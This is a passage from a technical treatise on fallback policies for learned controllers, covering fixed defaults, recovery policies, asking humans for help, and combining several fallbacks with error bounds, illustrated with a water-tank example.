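They trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews, and tested them on altered or unusual versions, such as noisy images and sketches. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs came to the constant, and this held for three loss functions and several kinds of network. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the network's weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, fixed numbers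 that each layer adds regardless of the input, and these add up to roughly the best constant.

An engineer can use this drift by choosing a training task in which the constant prediction leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues did so with a ten-class image task that gives a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option and took the option with the highest prediction. Averaged over all images, the reward for any fixed label is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, which is less than the 0 for abstaining, so a network whose predictions drift to these averages abstains. On four datasets, this network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label, and it received far less reward on unfamiliar images.

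Suppose the tank's controller read the level from a camera pointed at a dial, and a network predicted the next hour's reward for each pump setting. If training spread the levels evenly between 30 and 70 cubic metres and used both settings equally often, running the pump earned about 0.53 on average and leaving it off about 0.06. If the lens fogs over and the predictions drift to these averages, the controller runs the pump every hour, and a tank that started at 50 overflows after two or three hours. The engineers could add a third option, handing over to the threshold rule, with its reward fixed at 0.6, so that the controller hands over when the lens fogs. With a clear lens, it would still run the pump itself between about 42 and 64 cubic metres, where running earns more than 0.6. The threshold rule would need its own float gauge, since it could not read the dial through a fogged lens either.

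The drift is too irregular to replace a coverage test. Kang and colleagues found that it did not occur with images deliberately altered to cause errors. It also did not occur with one type of noise on photographs of faces, where a network trained to estimate age gave higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. They tested no control tasks. Even where the drift occurs, the average of many good actions can be a bad one. A network trained to copy a driver's steering would drift towards the average angle, which is roughly straight ahead and would be wrong in a bend.

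### Fixed actions

The simplest deliberate choice is to use one action for every uncovered state, usually stopping. A car travelling at 30 metres a second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops after 5 seconds and 75 metres, and then stays at rest without further control. But if a small four-rotor drone hovering at 20 metres stops its motors, it hits the ground two seconds later at about 70 kilometres an hour. An aeroplane that loses power can glide, but somebody still has to fly it to a place where it can land.

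What matters is whether the machine can keep taking the action indefinitely. Let f(s,d) be the set of states that can follow when the machine takes the fixed action d in state s. The action is a safe default within a set of states G if G contains no failures and

$$f(s,d) \subseteq G \quad \text{for every } s \in G.$$

For a braking car, G contains the states in which the car is stopped in a safe place or is moving with enough clear road ahead to stop in one. Ice shrinks G because it lengthens the stopping distance. A car on a level crossing is outside G even when it is stationary. For a drone in the air with its motors off, G is empty.

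No fixed action keeps the tank safe indefinitely either. Starting at 50 cubic metres, the tank empties in about five hours with the pump off, since it loses 10 cubic metres an hour on average, and fills in two or three hours with the pump on. But leaving the pump off is safe for the first two hours, because the town draws at most 40 cubic metres in that time. A fixed action that eventually fails can still be useful if something better takes over before then.

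Repeating the last command suits machines whose surroundings change slowly compared with the control step, but it fails at transitions. For example, a car that leaves a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 15 metres a second and keeps its steering angle is about 1.1 metres off its line after one second. The last command may also have been wrong when the learned policy chose it. If the coverage test requires several alarms in a row before switching, as in the video player that Rotman and colleagues tested, the policy chose that command in a state that was already unfamiliar.

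Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, measured how often a default can replace a learned policy. They wanted to make trained policies easier to understand by finding the decisions that matter, but their measurements also show how much a default lowers performance. They ran each policy 1,000 or 5,000 times, depending on the task, and in each run replaced its action with the default in randomly selected states. They counted a run as a success if it reached a set score.

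A state ranks high if runs tended to succeed with the learned action there and to fail with the default. Suppose 80 runs used the learned action in some state and 60 succeeded, while 20 runs used the default and 3 succeeded. The success rate is 75 per cent with the learned action and 15 per cent with the default, so the decision in that state matters. The scoring formulas come from software testing, where testers use them to find faulty lines of code by comparing which lines ran in passing and failing tests.

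To check the ranking, they kept the learned action only in the top-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. The table below shows how much of the learned policy they had to keep to recover 90 per cent of its original performance. CartPole is the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, MiniGrid is a maze with one wall to get past, and the others are Atari video games.

| Task | States kept, default "repeat last action" | Steps using the learned policy | States kept, default "random action" | Steps using the learned policy |
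|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 41% | 61% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 76% | 51% | 72% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 40% | 96% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 37% | 95% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 97% | 20% | 71% |
| Qbert | 40% | 84% | never reached | never reached |

The percentages of states overstate how well the default works, because many of the counted states come up rarely. A learned policy kept in 40 per cent of states can still choose nearly every action. With "repeat last action" as the default, 17 of the 23 Atari games reached the 90 per cent mark, but in 13 of those the learned policy still acted in more than 80 per cent of steps. The figures are also slightly too favourable because Pouget and colleagues used four scoring formulas and reported the best result at each point.

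Replacing "repeat last action" with a random action made little difference in some tasks and a large difference in others. In CartPole, the learned policy had to act in 61 per cent of steps instead of 22. Three games that had reached 90 per cent no longer did, while Phoenix improved. Pouget and colleagues reasonably conclude that the choice of default does not affect their findings about the ranking. But the differences matter to an engineer choosing a fallback, since a default that works in one task can be poor in another.

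The game Boxing comes closest to the situation of a deployed controller. In the final test, 75 per cent of the states had never appeared during the ranking, so the policy took the default action in them. It recovered only 30 per cent of its original performance, even with every ranked decision restored. In CartPole, the pole is usually near the centre, but the policy's decisions matter most when the pole is about to fall. Those states are rare in training data, so they are also where a coverage test is most likely to trigger the default.

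### Hand-built controllers

A hand-built controller can react to the state, so it can keep the liquid in a tank between two levels or keep a drone in the air. It needs working sensors and actuators, and people who understand the process well enough to write the rule. It fails when the process no longer matches their understanding.

Queueing networks suit this kind of fallback. Data packets arrive at several queues, and a server chooses which queue to serve next. Since a queue can grow without limit, no training data can cover every state. Simple rules, such as always serving the longest queue, keep the queues from growing forever whenever any rule can. But these rules often leave packets waiting longer than necessary. *RL-QN* (Liu, Xie and Modiano, 2020) uses a learned policy when the queues are short and a known stabilising rule when they are long.

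The controller learns while it runs the real network. It uses the responses it observes to estimate a simplified model in which each queue holds at most U packets and further arrivals disappear. In some periods the controller acts at random below the threshold U to collect observations for this model. In others it computes the best policy for the model and applies it to the real network. Random periods become rarer as the estimates improve.

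The stabilising rule must push long queues back down. Formally, there must be a measure of congestion $\Phi_0$, called a Lyapunov function, that falls on average under the rule whenever the longest queue is at least some length $B_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Phi_0(Q_{t+1}) - \Phi_0(Q_t) \,\big|\, Q_t\bigr] \le -\varepsilon_0.$$

Here $Q_t$ is the list of queue lengths at time t, and $\varepsilon_0$ is a positive constant. When the learned policy is in use, the boundary between the two policies depends on a second congestion measure of this kind, which falls on average under the best policy for the simplified model. Liu and colleagues place the boundary so that the longest queue inside it is at most U − W, where W is the most a queue can change in one step. The learned policy can therefore never take the system outside the states it trained on.

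The combined controller's average backlog exceeds the best possible one by a gap that shrinks as U grows, for two reasons. The learned policy keeps the queues short, so the probability of being at the boundary falls exponentially with U. And when the queues do cross it, the stabilising rule brings them back in a time that grows only as a power of U. Multiplying the two gives a gap of at most a constant times

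$$\frac{U^{\,1+\max(2\alpha,\gamma)}}{e^{U}}.$$

The exponent α describes how fast $\Phi_0$ grows with the longest queue. γ describes how the time to get from one state to another grows with the distance between them, and is not a discount factor here. If the numerator is U³, the fraction is 0.84 at U = 5, 0.045 at U = 10 and about 0.00002 at U = 20. The proof covers the average backlog in late periods, once learning is nearly complete. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the same bound holds for the average over all time.

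In simulations with two queues, the average backlog settled at 2.38 packets with a threshold of U = 5 and at 2.24 with U = 10 or U = 20, so a fairly small threshold gave most of the gain. At U = 8, the backlog was 23.1 per cent lower than with the longest-queue rule, and computing took 1.17 times as long. With ten queues, the longest-queue rule averaged 7.6 packets, while the combined controller averaged about 6, close to the optimum, once U passed 10. In a routing task with two paths, the combined controller converged to the best possible result. On a small network switch, it beat the stabilising rule under uneven traffic but only matched it under heavy, even traffic, where the rule was already nearly optimal.

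With U = 10, ten queues have 11¹⁰ states, or about 26 billion, which is too many for the general method. For the ten-queue result, Liu and colleagues therefore used the known result that the best policy serves the non-empty queue with the highest service rate, which left only ten rates to learn. Random exploration is also acceptable here only because a bad choice delays some packets, whereas the same exploration in a real water tank would make it overflow.

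A complete fallback policy can also help with planning before it takes control. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a planning method that has driven a golf cart among pedestrians. The method looks a limited number of steps ahead and simulates a default policy from there on. This gives a cautious estimate of each plan's value, because the machine could do at least that well by switching to the default at that point. The default can be a simple heuristic or even random actions, but a better default gives a more accurate estimate.

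### Learned recovery policies

It is hard to write a rule that gets a fallen four-legged robot back on its feet from any position, so engineers can instead train a second policy, called a recovery policy. This policy is usually trained to return the robot to states covered by the main policy's training, where the main policy takes over again.

Ordinary training does not by itself teach an agent to return to familiar states. *You Only Live Once* (2022) studied agents that must finish a task in one attempt, without being reset. An agent that kept training on the task's own reward could drift for a very long time after leaving familiar states, especially if the reward came only at the goal. The paper's method, QWALE, guided the agent back by adding a reward for states that resemble earlier data. *SeRO* similarly retrains robotic agents to return to the states they learned in.

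*Back to the Manifold* (2022) computes the recovery action without further training. It represents each observation s as a point E(s), in such a way that a robot movement shifts the point by the same amount. It then estimates how densely the training data fill the space around each point and moves the robot towards higher density:

$$\pi_R(s) = \eta\,\nabla_z\, \rho(E(s)),$$

where z is the point E(s), ρ is the estimated density and η sets the size of the movement. This works best near the data. If the density around a training point follows a bell curve one centimetre wide, the slope five centimetres away is about 30,000 times weaker than at one centimetre, so the robot would hardly move. The direction of higher density can also lead straight through an obstacle.

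Another option is to train the recovery policy to reduce risk. *SEVI* (2026) rewards it with the negative of a safety critic's risk estimate. The paper advises against learning the recovery behaviour on the physical robot, because the robot would have to practise close to failure, where experiments can damage it. However, a recovery policy trained on a critic inherits the critic's errors. At 10 cubic metres the tank's safety critic estimates zero risk for both pump settings, so a recovery policy trained on it would get no more reward for turning the pump on than for leaving it off.

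Recovery policies learned from a fixed dataset have a similar weakness. *RecoveryChaining* (2024) points out that they depend heavily on how well the data identify the safe states, and that they tend to stay too close to the data. Policies learned from human demonstrations have the same weakness unless an expert also demonstrates recoveries during operation, which is expensive.

Simulation avoids these problems, but training can take many practice runs and miss states that occur in operation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained recovery policies for two simulated walking bodies and a Go1, a four-legged robot, starting each run from strongly randomised joint positions. Training took 3 to 10 million steps. Since a run lasted at most 250 steps, the Go1 needed at least 40,000 runs. The starting positions did not include the robot lying face down, although the main policy could put it there during operation.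 *SafeExplorer* therefore treats success from the randomised starts separately from success in operation, where the states are probably harder.

If another existing policy can already handle the difficult states, its runs can be used to train a recovery policy without new practice. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested policies for robot arms in simulation and found that states that are hard for one policy are often recoverable for another. Its training method picks scenarios in which the main policy recovers less than 40 per cent of the time and at least one alternative recovers more than 60 per cent of the time. It then trains a correction policy on the alternatives' successful runs. The correction policy takes over for 30 steps before the main policy continues. Both policies receive the same observations, however, so a blocked camera would affect both.

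### Asking a person for help

A person can deal with situations that no engineer foresaw, but is useful as a fallback only if they are available, know what to do and respond in time. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 150 metres in the five seconds an operator might take to respond, which is twice the distance it needs to stop. The car therefore needs another default while it waits. A separate problem is that one remote operator may receive several calls at once.

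The request for help must also come early enough to prevent a mistake. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested asking for help in CoinRun, a platform game. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, so agents learn to run right instead of looking for the coin, and they miss it when it is elsewhere. Asking for help consistently improved their scores, but when the request depended on the agent's internal state, it came only after the agent had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the network did not represent the coin at all, so its internal state did not change when the coin moved.

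A late request for help does the most harm when the machine cannot undo what it has done, for example when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues train an agent to detect and avoid such irreversible states. The agent asks for help if it enters one anyway, so the supervisor does not have to watch constantly. This approach suits damage that a person can repair by putting the object back, but not a crash.

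Recovery can also reduce the number of calls to a supervisor. RECO, a method by Spaan and co-workers, learns two policies from the same recorded expert runs. One copies the expert, and the other steers from unknown states back towards the recorded ones. Since the records contain no examples from unknown states, RECO uses simplified descriptions of the state, in which an unknown state can look like a known one. If the rule is to call a supervisor in every unknown state, each successful return avoids the calls that would have followed. But a misleading simplification could make the machine steer in the wrong direction without calling a supervisor.

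Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask whether an agent can stay safe while needing less and less help. At each step t, the agent receives an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, whose action it then takes. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe. The agent's overall chance of avoiding one over T steps is the product

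$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Standard learning theory requires only that the average loss per step go to zero, which is far too weak for avoiding catastrophes. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe at each step is 1/√T. This goes to zero as T grows, but with 10,000 steps it is still 1 per cent per step, and the chance of surviving every step is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, which is practically zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the chance of avoiding a catastrophe over all steps to approach the mentor's, while the share of steps with a request falls to zero.

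They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. Writing π^m for the mentor's policy, there must be a constant L such that

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

If the agent in situation x uses the mentor's advice for a nearby situation x′, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, if an operator runs the pump at 40 cubic metres, running it at 41 should be nearly as safe.

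In the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. This is because the mentor's policy may be so irregular that the answers collected so far are of little use for the next input.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. Suppose the tank's operator runs the pump below some level that the agent does not know. An opponent who controls the inputs could always present a level halfway between the highest level known to mean "run" and the lowest known to mean "off", so the agent would never stop being unsure. For such threshold rules, the guarantee also requires inputs that nobody can choose so precisely. Natural variation in the town's demand would satisfy this. Under these conditions,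 Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the rate of requests and the extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero.

Their result supports asking for help as a fallback, but its assumptions leave out much of what makes asking difficult in practice. The mentor in the model always answers within the step, and the agent can become only about as safe as the mentor. The agent must also judge how similar two states are by the right quantities. An agent that receives no sign of a leaking pipe would treat the tank as sound and apply the operator's old advice.

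### Matching the fallback to the failure

A fallback has to work in the states that trigger it, and those states often result from a fault that also affects the fallback. The table compares three fallbacks for the tank in four situations, assuming the coverage test has detected each one. The operator takes half an hour to respond, and the pump stays as it is until then.

| Situation | Pump off | Threshold rule | Operator |
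|---|---|---|---|
| Level 10 after an outage, pump off but working again | 50% chance of running dry within the hour | Safe | Just in time at the highest demand |
| Level gauge stuck at 40, pump off | Runs dry eventually | Leaves the pump off, so the tank runs dry eventually | Safe if there is a second gauge |
| Pipe leaking 15 cubic metres an hour, level 30, pump off | 25% chance of running dry within the hour | Same as "pump off" for this hour | In time to start the pump |
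| Pump broken, level 50 | Runs dry eventually | Runs dry eventually | At least two hours left to reduce demand or repair the pump |

The threshold rule needs a correct reading, the expected outflow and a working pump, and it fails in every row but the first because one of these is missing. With the leak, it fails because it starts the pump only below 30 cubic metres, which is enough water for an hour at normal demand but not with the extra loss. Starting the pump below 40 cubic metres would be enough, since the tank can lose at most 35 in an hour. A learned recovery policy could likewise handle the leak only if the engineers had simulated leaks during its training.

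The operator is useful in every row but too slow for some machines. Engineers can have a simple rule act at once while the operator considers the problem, or they can keep several automatic fallbacks and choose among them. Either arrangement helps only if its parts do not all rely on the same gauge, power supply or model of the process.

To judge a fallback, engineers have to test it from the states in which the controller hands over. A test of the tank's rule from levels spread evenly between 0 and 100 would include few cases with a leaking pipe or a stuck gauge, and those may be most of the cases that matter. *SafeExplorer* recommends screening a recovery controller by its catch rate, which is how often it rescues the machine. If the fallback prevents 95 per cent of failures from randomly chosen states but only 60 per cent from the states at handover, engineers should judge it by the lower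 figure.

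## Combining several fallback policies

An engineer who keeps several automatic fallbacks needs a rule for choosing among them. A car that has to give up its learned policy might brake in its lane, pull onto the hard shoulder or drop back behind the vehicle ahead, and each suits some situations better than others. The natural rule is to use the best fallback, which can mean three different things, each leading to a different controller.

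### Three meanings of "best"

Engineers can test every fallback before deployment and install only the one with the highest average score, so the controller doesn't have to select a fallback at run time.

A controller with several fallback policies can store an estimate of each one's value in every state, usually in a critic, and follow the one with the highest estimate in the current state. If it has a model of the process, it can instead simulate each fallback from the current state, a method called rollout, and follow the one that does best. Both methods produce a best-of-n combination, a fallback policy that follows whichever of n given policies has the highest estimated value in each state.

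Suppose the controller hands over in state A half the time and in state B half the time, and two rules have these values:

| | Value from A | Value from B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Rule 2 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Better rule in each state | At least 10 | At least 9 | At least 9.5 |

The best single rule is rule 2, with an average of 6.5. Choosing by state gives at least 9.5, and it can give more because the controller can choose again later. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. Rule 1 gets a reward of 8.2 in A and then moves to B, where it gets 0.2 a step, so its value from A is 8.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 10. Rule 2 gets 0.9 a step in B, so its value from B is 9. The combination follows rule 1 from A to B and then switches to rule 2, so its value from A is 8.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 16.3 and its average is 12.65.

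The best single rule also depends on how often each state occurs. If 80 per cent of handovers happened in A, rule 1 would average 8.4 and rule 2 only 5. A controller that chooses a rule for each state does not need these frequencies.

### Why choosing by state is never worse

If the values are exact, the combination is never worse than the best of its members, whichever state it starts from. This holds even though each value in the table is calculated for a controller that follows one rule from then on, while the combination can switch between rules.

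Let $v_i(s)$ be the value of fallback i in state s, and let $m(s)$ be the largest of these values. Suppose fallback i is the best one in s. The combination takes i's action, receives the reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The best fallback in s′ is worth at least as much as i is there, so

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma\, m(s')\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma\, v_i(s')\bigr] \;=\; v_i(s) \;=\; m(s).$$

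One step of the combination, followed by whichever fallback is then best, is therefore worth at least m(s). The same argument applies in s′ and in every later state, so after k steps

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^{k} m(s_k)\bigr] \;\ge\; m(s).$$

As k grows, the last term shrinks to zero because γ is below 1 and the values are bounded. The rest converges to the value of following the combination forever, so that value is at least m(s).

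Chang (2008), in *Stochastic Iterative Approximation for Parallel Rollout and Policy Switching*, calls this rule policy switching and credits the result to Chang, Givan and Chong (2004). Their paper, *Parallel Rollout for Online Solution of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extended rollout from one hand-built policy to several. The motive was that engineers who schedule data packets with deadlines already have rules such as "earliest deadline first" and "highest priority first", and each may be nearly optimal in some states. Chang's thesis, *On-line sampling-based control for network queueing problems*, tested parallel rollout on packet scheduling and buffer management, where it improved on several known methods in simulated traffic.

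Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) proved a closely related theorem in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They call their rule generalised policy improvement, because it extends Bellman's classic result about improving a single policy. They wanted to reuse old policies when a robot gets a new task, but the theorem applies equally to a set of fallbacks. All three rules carry the guarantee, but they compare different quantities:

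| Rule | What the controller maximises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy switching | $v_i(s)$, over the fallbacks | A value estimate for each fallback |
| Generalised policy improvement | The value of taking action a once and then following fallback i, over both a and i | A value estimate for each fallback and action |
| Parallel rollout | $\mathbb{E}[r + \gamma \max_i v_i(s')]$, over the actions | Value estimates and a model of the process |

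Unlike policy switching, the other two methods can take an action that none of the fallbacks recommends. For example, if every fallback in a car would immediately brake hard, parallel rollout might still show that steering for half a second and then braking is better.

The advantage over the best single policy can be very large. Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024), who call policy switching "max-following", give several small examples in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*. One amounts to a corridor with three positions, where every move earns 1 and pushing against an end earns nothing. Always going right or always going left earns at most 2. The combination walks back and forth and earns 1 at every step, so its advantage grows with the length of the run.

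But the combination can also perform far worse than the best possible policy. In another of their examples, only one fallback has any value in the current state, and it earns a tiny reward and then nothing. A better route starts with an action whose fallback has no value there, and it leads to a reward at nearly every later step. The combination takes the tiny reward because it calculates each fallback's value as if that fallback would be followed to the end. From a different starting state, all three fallbacks have a value of zero, and only one of the three tied actions leads to the good route. The outcome then depends on how the program breaks ties, which may again depend on the order in which the options are listed.

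### How errors in the estimates add up

A real controller has only estimates of the values. Suppose every estimate is wrong by at most e. The controller might then choose a fallback whose estimate is e too high over the best one, whose estimate is e too low. The true value of its choice can therefore be as much as 2e below m(s), and the one-step inequality weakens to

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma\, m(s')\bigr] \;\ge\; m(s) - 2e.$$

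The controller can lose 2e in this way at every step. Adding up the discounted losses gives $2e(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = 2e/(1-\gamma)$, so the value of the combination, $v_C$, satisfies

$$v_C(s) \;\ge\; \max_i v_i(s) - \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, an error of 0.1 can reduce the value achieved by 0.2 × 20 = 4. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to at most 20, so an error of 0.5% of the range can cause a loss of 20% of it. This worst case requires the errors to make the controller choose wrongly at every step, and typical losses should be much smaller.

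Barreto and colleagues obtained the same bound for generalised policy improvement and note that it is identical to the bound for improving a single policy. The number of fallbacks does not appear in the bound but still matters, because e is the largest error in any of the estimates, and adding fallbacks gives more chances for a large error.

An engineer cannot measure e directly without knowing the true values. For parallel rollout, Chang gives a bound based on how consistent the estimates are with each other. If a fallback's estimated value in a state differs by at most δ from one step's reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, the loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An engineer with a model of the process can compute δ. If γ is 0.95 and δ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.4.

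All these bounds compare the combination with its best single member, so they do not limit how much it loses relative to what it would earn with exact values. Hussing and colleagues construct a case in which exact values lead the controller along a path that earns a point at almost every step, while arbitrarily small errors in those values send it the other way, where it earns nothing. The bound still holds because neither fallback alone would earn more than a tiny amount from the starting state.

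The fallback also acts mainly in uncovered states, so a best-of-n combination whose critic has the same coverage limits as the learned policy would choose largely by extrapolation. MaxIteration, the training method of Hussing and colleagues, deals with part of this problem by estimating values in the states that the combined controller actually reaches. It first estimates each policy's value in the starting states. It then takes one step with whichever policy looks best, estimates the values in the resulting states, and repeats this until the end of the run. However, the guarantee requires accurate estimates, with a permitted mean squared error proportional to $\varepsilon^3/(KH^4)$, where K is the number of policies, H is the length of a run and ε is the acceptable loss. Doubling the length of the run therefore makes the permitted error 16 times smaller.

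They tested a simplified version on simulated robot arms. Each test combined two policies trained for different tasks, such as putting a box in a bin and pushing a plate, to perform a new task, such as pushing the box. The controller reconsidered its choice only every few steps. In all the tests, the combination scored at least as well as the better of its two policies, and it improved more than that policy did when trained further on the same number of runs. In some tests it completed a task that neither policy could do alone. In others it collected more reward without completing the task more often, which for a fallback would mean a higher score but no more rescues.

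### Simulating the fallbacks from the current state

Rollout replaces the stored estimates with simulations from the machine's current state. Bertsekas (2010) describes a rollout algorithm as one that starts from a given heuristic, the base policy, and constructs a better one, and calls it simple and often surprisingly effective. Rollout simulates taking each available action for one step and following the base policy afterwards, then takes the action with the best result. A controller with several fallbacks has several base policies.

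The amount of computation depends on how much the controller compares. Suppose the water tank has three fallback rules, and the controller simulates each one 50 times over 24 hours. Policy switching then takes 3,600 simulated hours per decision. Parallel rollout with two pump settings and 20 sampled next levels for each takes 40 times as many, or 144,000. A controller that acts once an hour can easily do either, but a robot that acts 50 times a second has only 20 milliseconds per decision.

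Shorter simulations save time but ignore later consequences. *Simulation Based Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes and Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2020) gives the length needed to keep the loss relative to a single base policy below ε:

$$\tau > 1 + \log_{\gamma}\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{R_{\max}},$$

where τ is the number of simulated steps and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the simulations need 105 steps. The tank's 24 hours would be far too short for this guarantee, although they may be long enough in practice to rank three simple rules.

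A controller can also use its rollout policy as the base policy for a second round of rollout, which improves it again. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as feasible in some problems without randomness, but says that the computation needed for further rounds quickly becomes overwhelming. For the tank, each simulated hour of the second round would require simulating another 3,600 hours.

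The guarantee also depends on the kind of fallback the controller simulates. The proof above treats each fallback as a fixed rule, so continuing from the next state is the same as restarting there. This may not hold for a route planner with a time limit, which might find a good route from the current position, then a worse one when it runs again 50 metres further on. *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020) proves that rollout is no worse than its base heuristic if the heuristic meets a condition called sequential improvement, and notes that examples where rollout is worse are easy to construct if the condition fails. An engineer can guard against this by storing the best complete route found so far and switching only to a better one.

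Rollout needs a model that is accurate in the current state, so it does not remove the coverage problem. For example, when the tank's pipe leaks, a rule that starts the pump when the level falls below 40 cubic metres is safer than one that waits until it falls below 30. Both rules look safe in a model that omits the leak, so the controller might choose either, however many simulations it runs.

### Lucky estimates

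Simulations with random disturbances produce noisy averages, so choosing the fallback with the highest average favours those whose simulations happened to go well. Suppose ten fallbacks are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a bias of about 0.85 standard deviations for three options and about 2 for thirty.

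If a fallback's score has a standard deviation of 2 across runs, its average over 100 runs has a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of ten equally good fallbacks then looks about 0.3 better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, confirm that this bias shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, because luck then has less effect on which option scores highest.

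If all ten fallbacks are equally good, choosing the one with the highest estimate does no harm in itself. The bias matters when the controller also uses that estimate for something else. Suppose it calls an operator only if the best fallback's estimated chance of success is below 95 per cent. With enough noisy estimates, one will often exceed 95 per cent even if every fallback's true chance is 90 per cent, and the controller won't call the operator. A simple remedy is to simulate the chosen fallback again with new random disturbances and use the new average, which has no selection bias.

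Unequal noise is more serious, because it can change which fallback wins. Suppose experience suggests that fallbacks for some machine have values around 8, with a standard deviation of 2. Fallback 1 has an estimate of 10 with an error of about 1. Fallback 2 is slow to simulate, so it has only a few runs, and its estimate of 12 has an error of about 4. The standard Bayesian correction moves each estimate towards 8, and moves noisy estimates further:

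$$8 + \frac{2^2}{2^2 + 1^2}(10 - 8) = 9.6, \qquad 8 + \frac{2^2}{2^2 + 4^2}(12 - 8) = 8.8.$$

Fallback 1 is therefore the better choice despite its lower estimate. If all the errors had the same size, the correction would reduce every estimate in the same proportion and leave the ranking of the fallbacks unchanged. It would still help decide whether to call the operator.

### Switching between two escape routes

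Small errors can also prevent the machine from completing any of its fallbacks. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor with an exit ten steps away in each direction. One fallback walks to the left exit and the other to the right. Reaching an exit is worth 1, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, so both fallbacks have a value of 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599 in the middle.

One step to the right of the middle, the right exit is worth 0.630 and the left exit 0.569, so with exact values the robot would continue to the right. But if the critic underestimates the right exit by 0.031 there and overestimates the left exit by the same amount, the left exit looks slightly better and the robot turns back. In the middle, even a tiny error in favour of the right exit sends it right again. The robot moves back and forth forever, and the value of its behaviour drops from 0.599 to zero, even though each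 estimate was off by only about 5 per cent.

This is consistent with the error bound, which permits a loss of 2 × 0.031/0.05 = 1.24 here, but it shows that losses can accumulate over many steps. Limiting switches between fallbacks prevents the problem, for example by requiring the robot to follow a chosen fallback for some minimum time.

Without discounting, the robot can get stuck even with exact values. If the value is the probability of eventually reaching an exit, both fallbacks have a value of 1 everywhere, and a bad tie-breaking rule can send the robot back and forth forever. The proof fails here because its last term no longer shrinks to zero. The value of a fallback that has to reach a safe place should therefore include a penalty for delay.

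### When value does not measure safety

The theorem's guarantee applies only to the quantity that the value measures. The tank's reward combines a bonus for good pressure with a penalty for overflowing or running dry. Suppose the engineers add a second fallback rule that keeps pumping up to 70 cubic metres, and the controller compares the rules by their reward over the coming hour. At 65 cubic metres, pumping gives a higher reward on average despite the risk of an overflow, so the combined policy chooses the second rule, which is the wrong choice for a fallback meant to prevent overflows.

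A larger penalty would change the choice, and Barreto and colleagues' method makes such a change cheap. They split the reward into several quantities with a weight for each, and store what each policy is expected to accumulate of every quantity. They call these stored totals successor features. The value of a policy is then the weighted sum of its totals:

$$v_i(s) = w_1 \psi_{i,1}(s) + w_2 \psi_{i,2}(s) + \dots$$

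Suppose that from some state, one tank rule accumulates 6 discounted hours of good pressure and 0.05 discounted overflows, and another accumulates 4 hours and no overflows. With a penalty of 20 per overflow, their values are 5 and 4, so the controller chooses the riskier rule. With a penalty of 200, their values are −4 and 4, so it chooses the safer one. Engineers can change the penalty weight without training new critics. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that the guarantee for the combination does not depend on successor features, so engineers can combine policies without successor features or use successor features without combining policies.

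Engineers can also define value by failures alone, with a reward of −1 at the first failure and 0 otherwise. The combination then protects against failure directly, but discounting distorts the comparison between fallbacks. At a discount factor of 0.95, a failure 60 steps ahead counts about 5 per cent as much as an immediate one, so a fallback that only postpones a crash can look almost safe.

The guarantee still holds without discounting when the goal is to avoid failure, but not when it is to reach an exit. The value is then minus the probability of ever failing, so it is never positive. The last term in the proof can therefore only lower the left side of the inequality, and the inequality stays true without it. So with exact values, the combination's probability of ever failing is no higher than that of its safest member. The robot in the corridor would satisfy this by never leaving, unless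 the engineers also counted staying too long as a failure.

### A fixed order of preference

Some fallbacks are hard to compare on one scale. A humanoid robot that loses control during a flip might still land on its feet, or it might have to fall and protect its head. To give both fallbacks a single score, an engineer would have to decide how many points an abandoned flip, a scratched hand and a broken camera are each worth.

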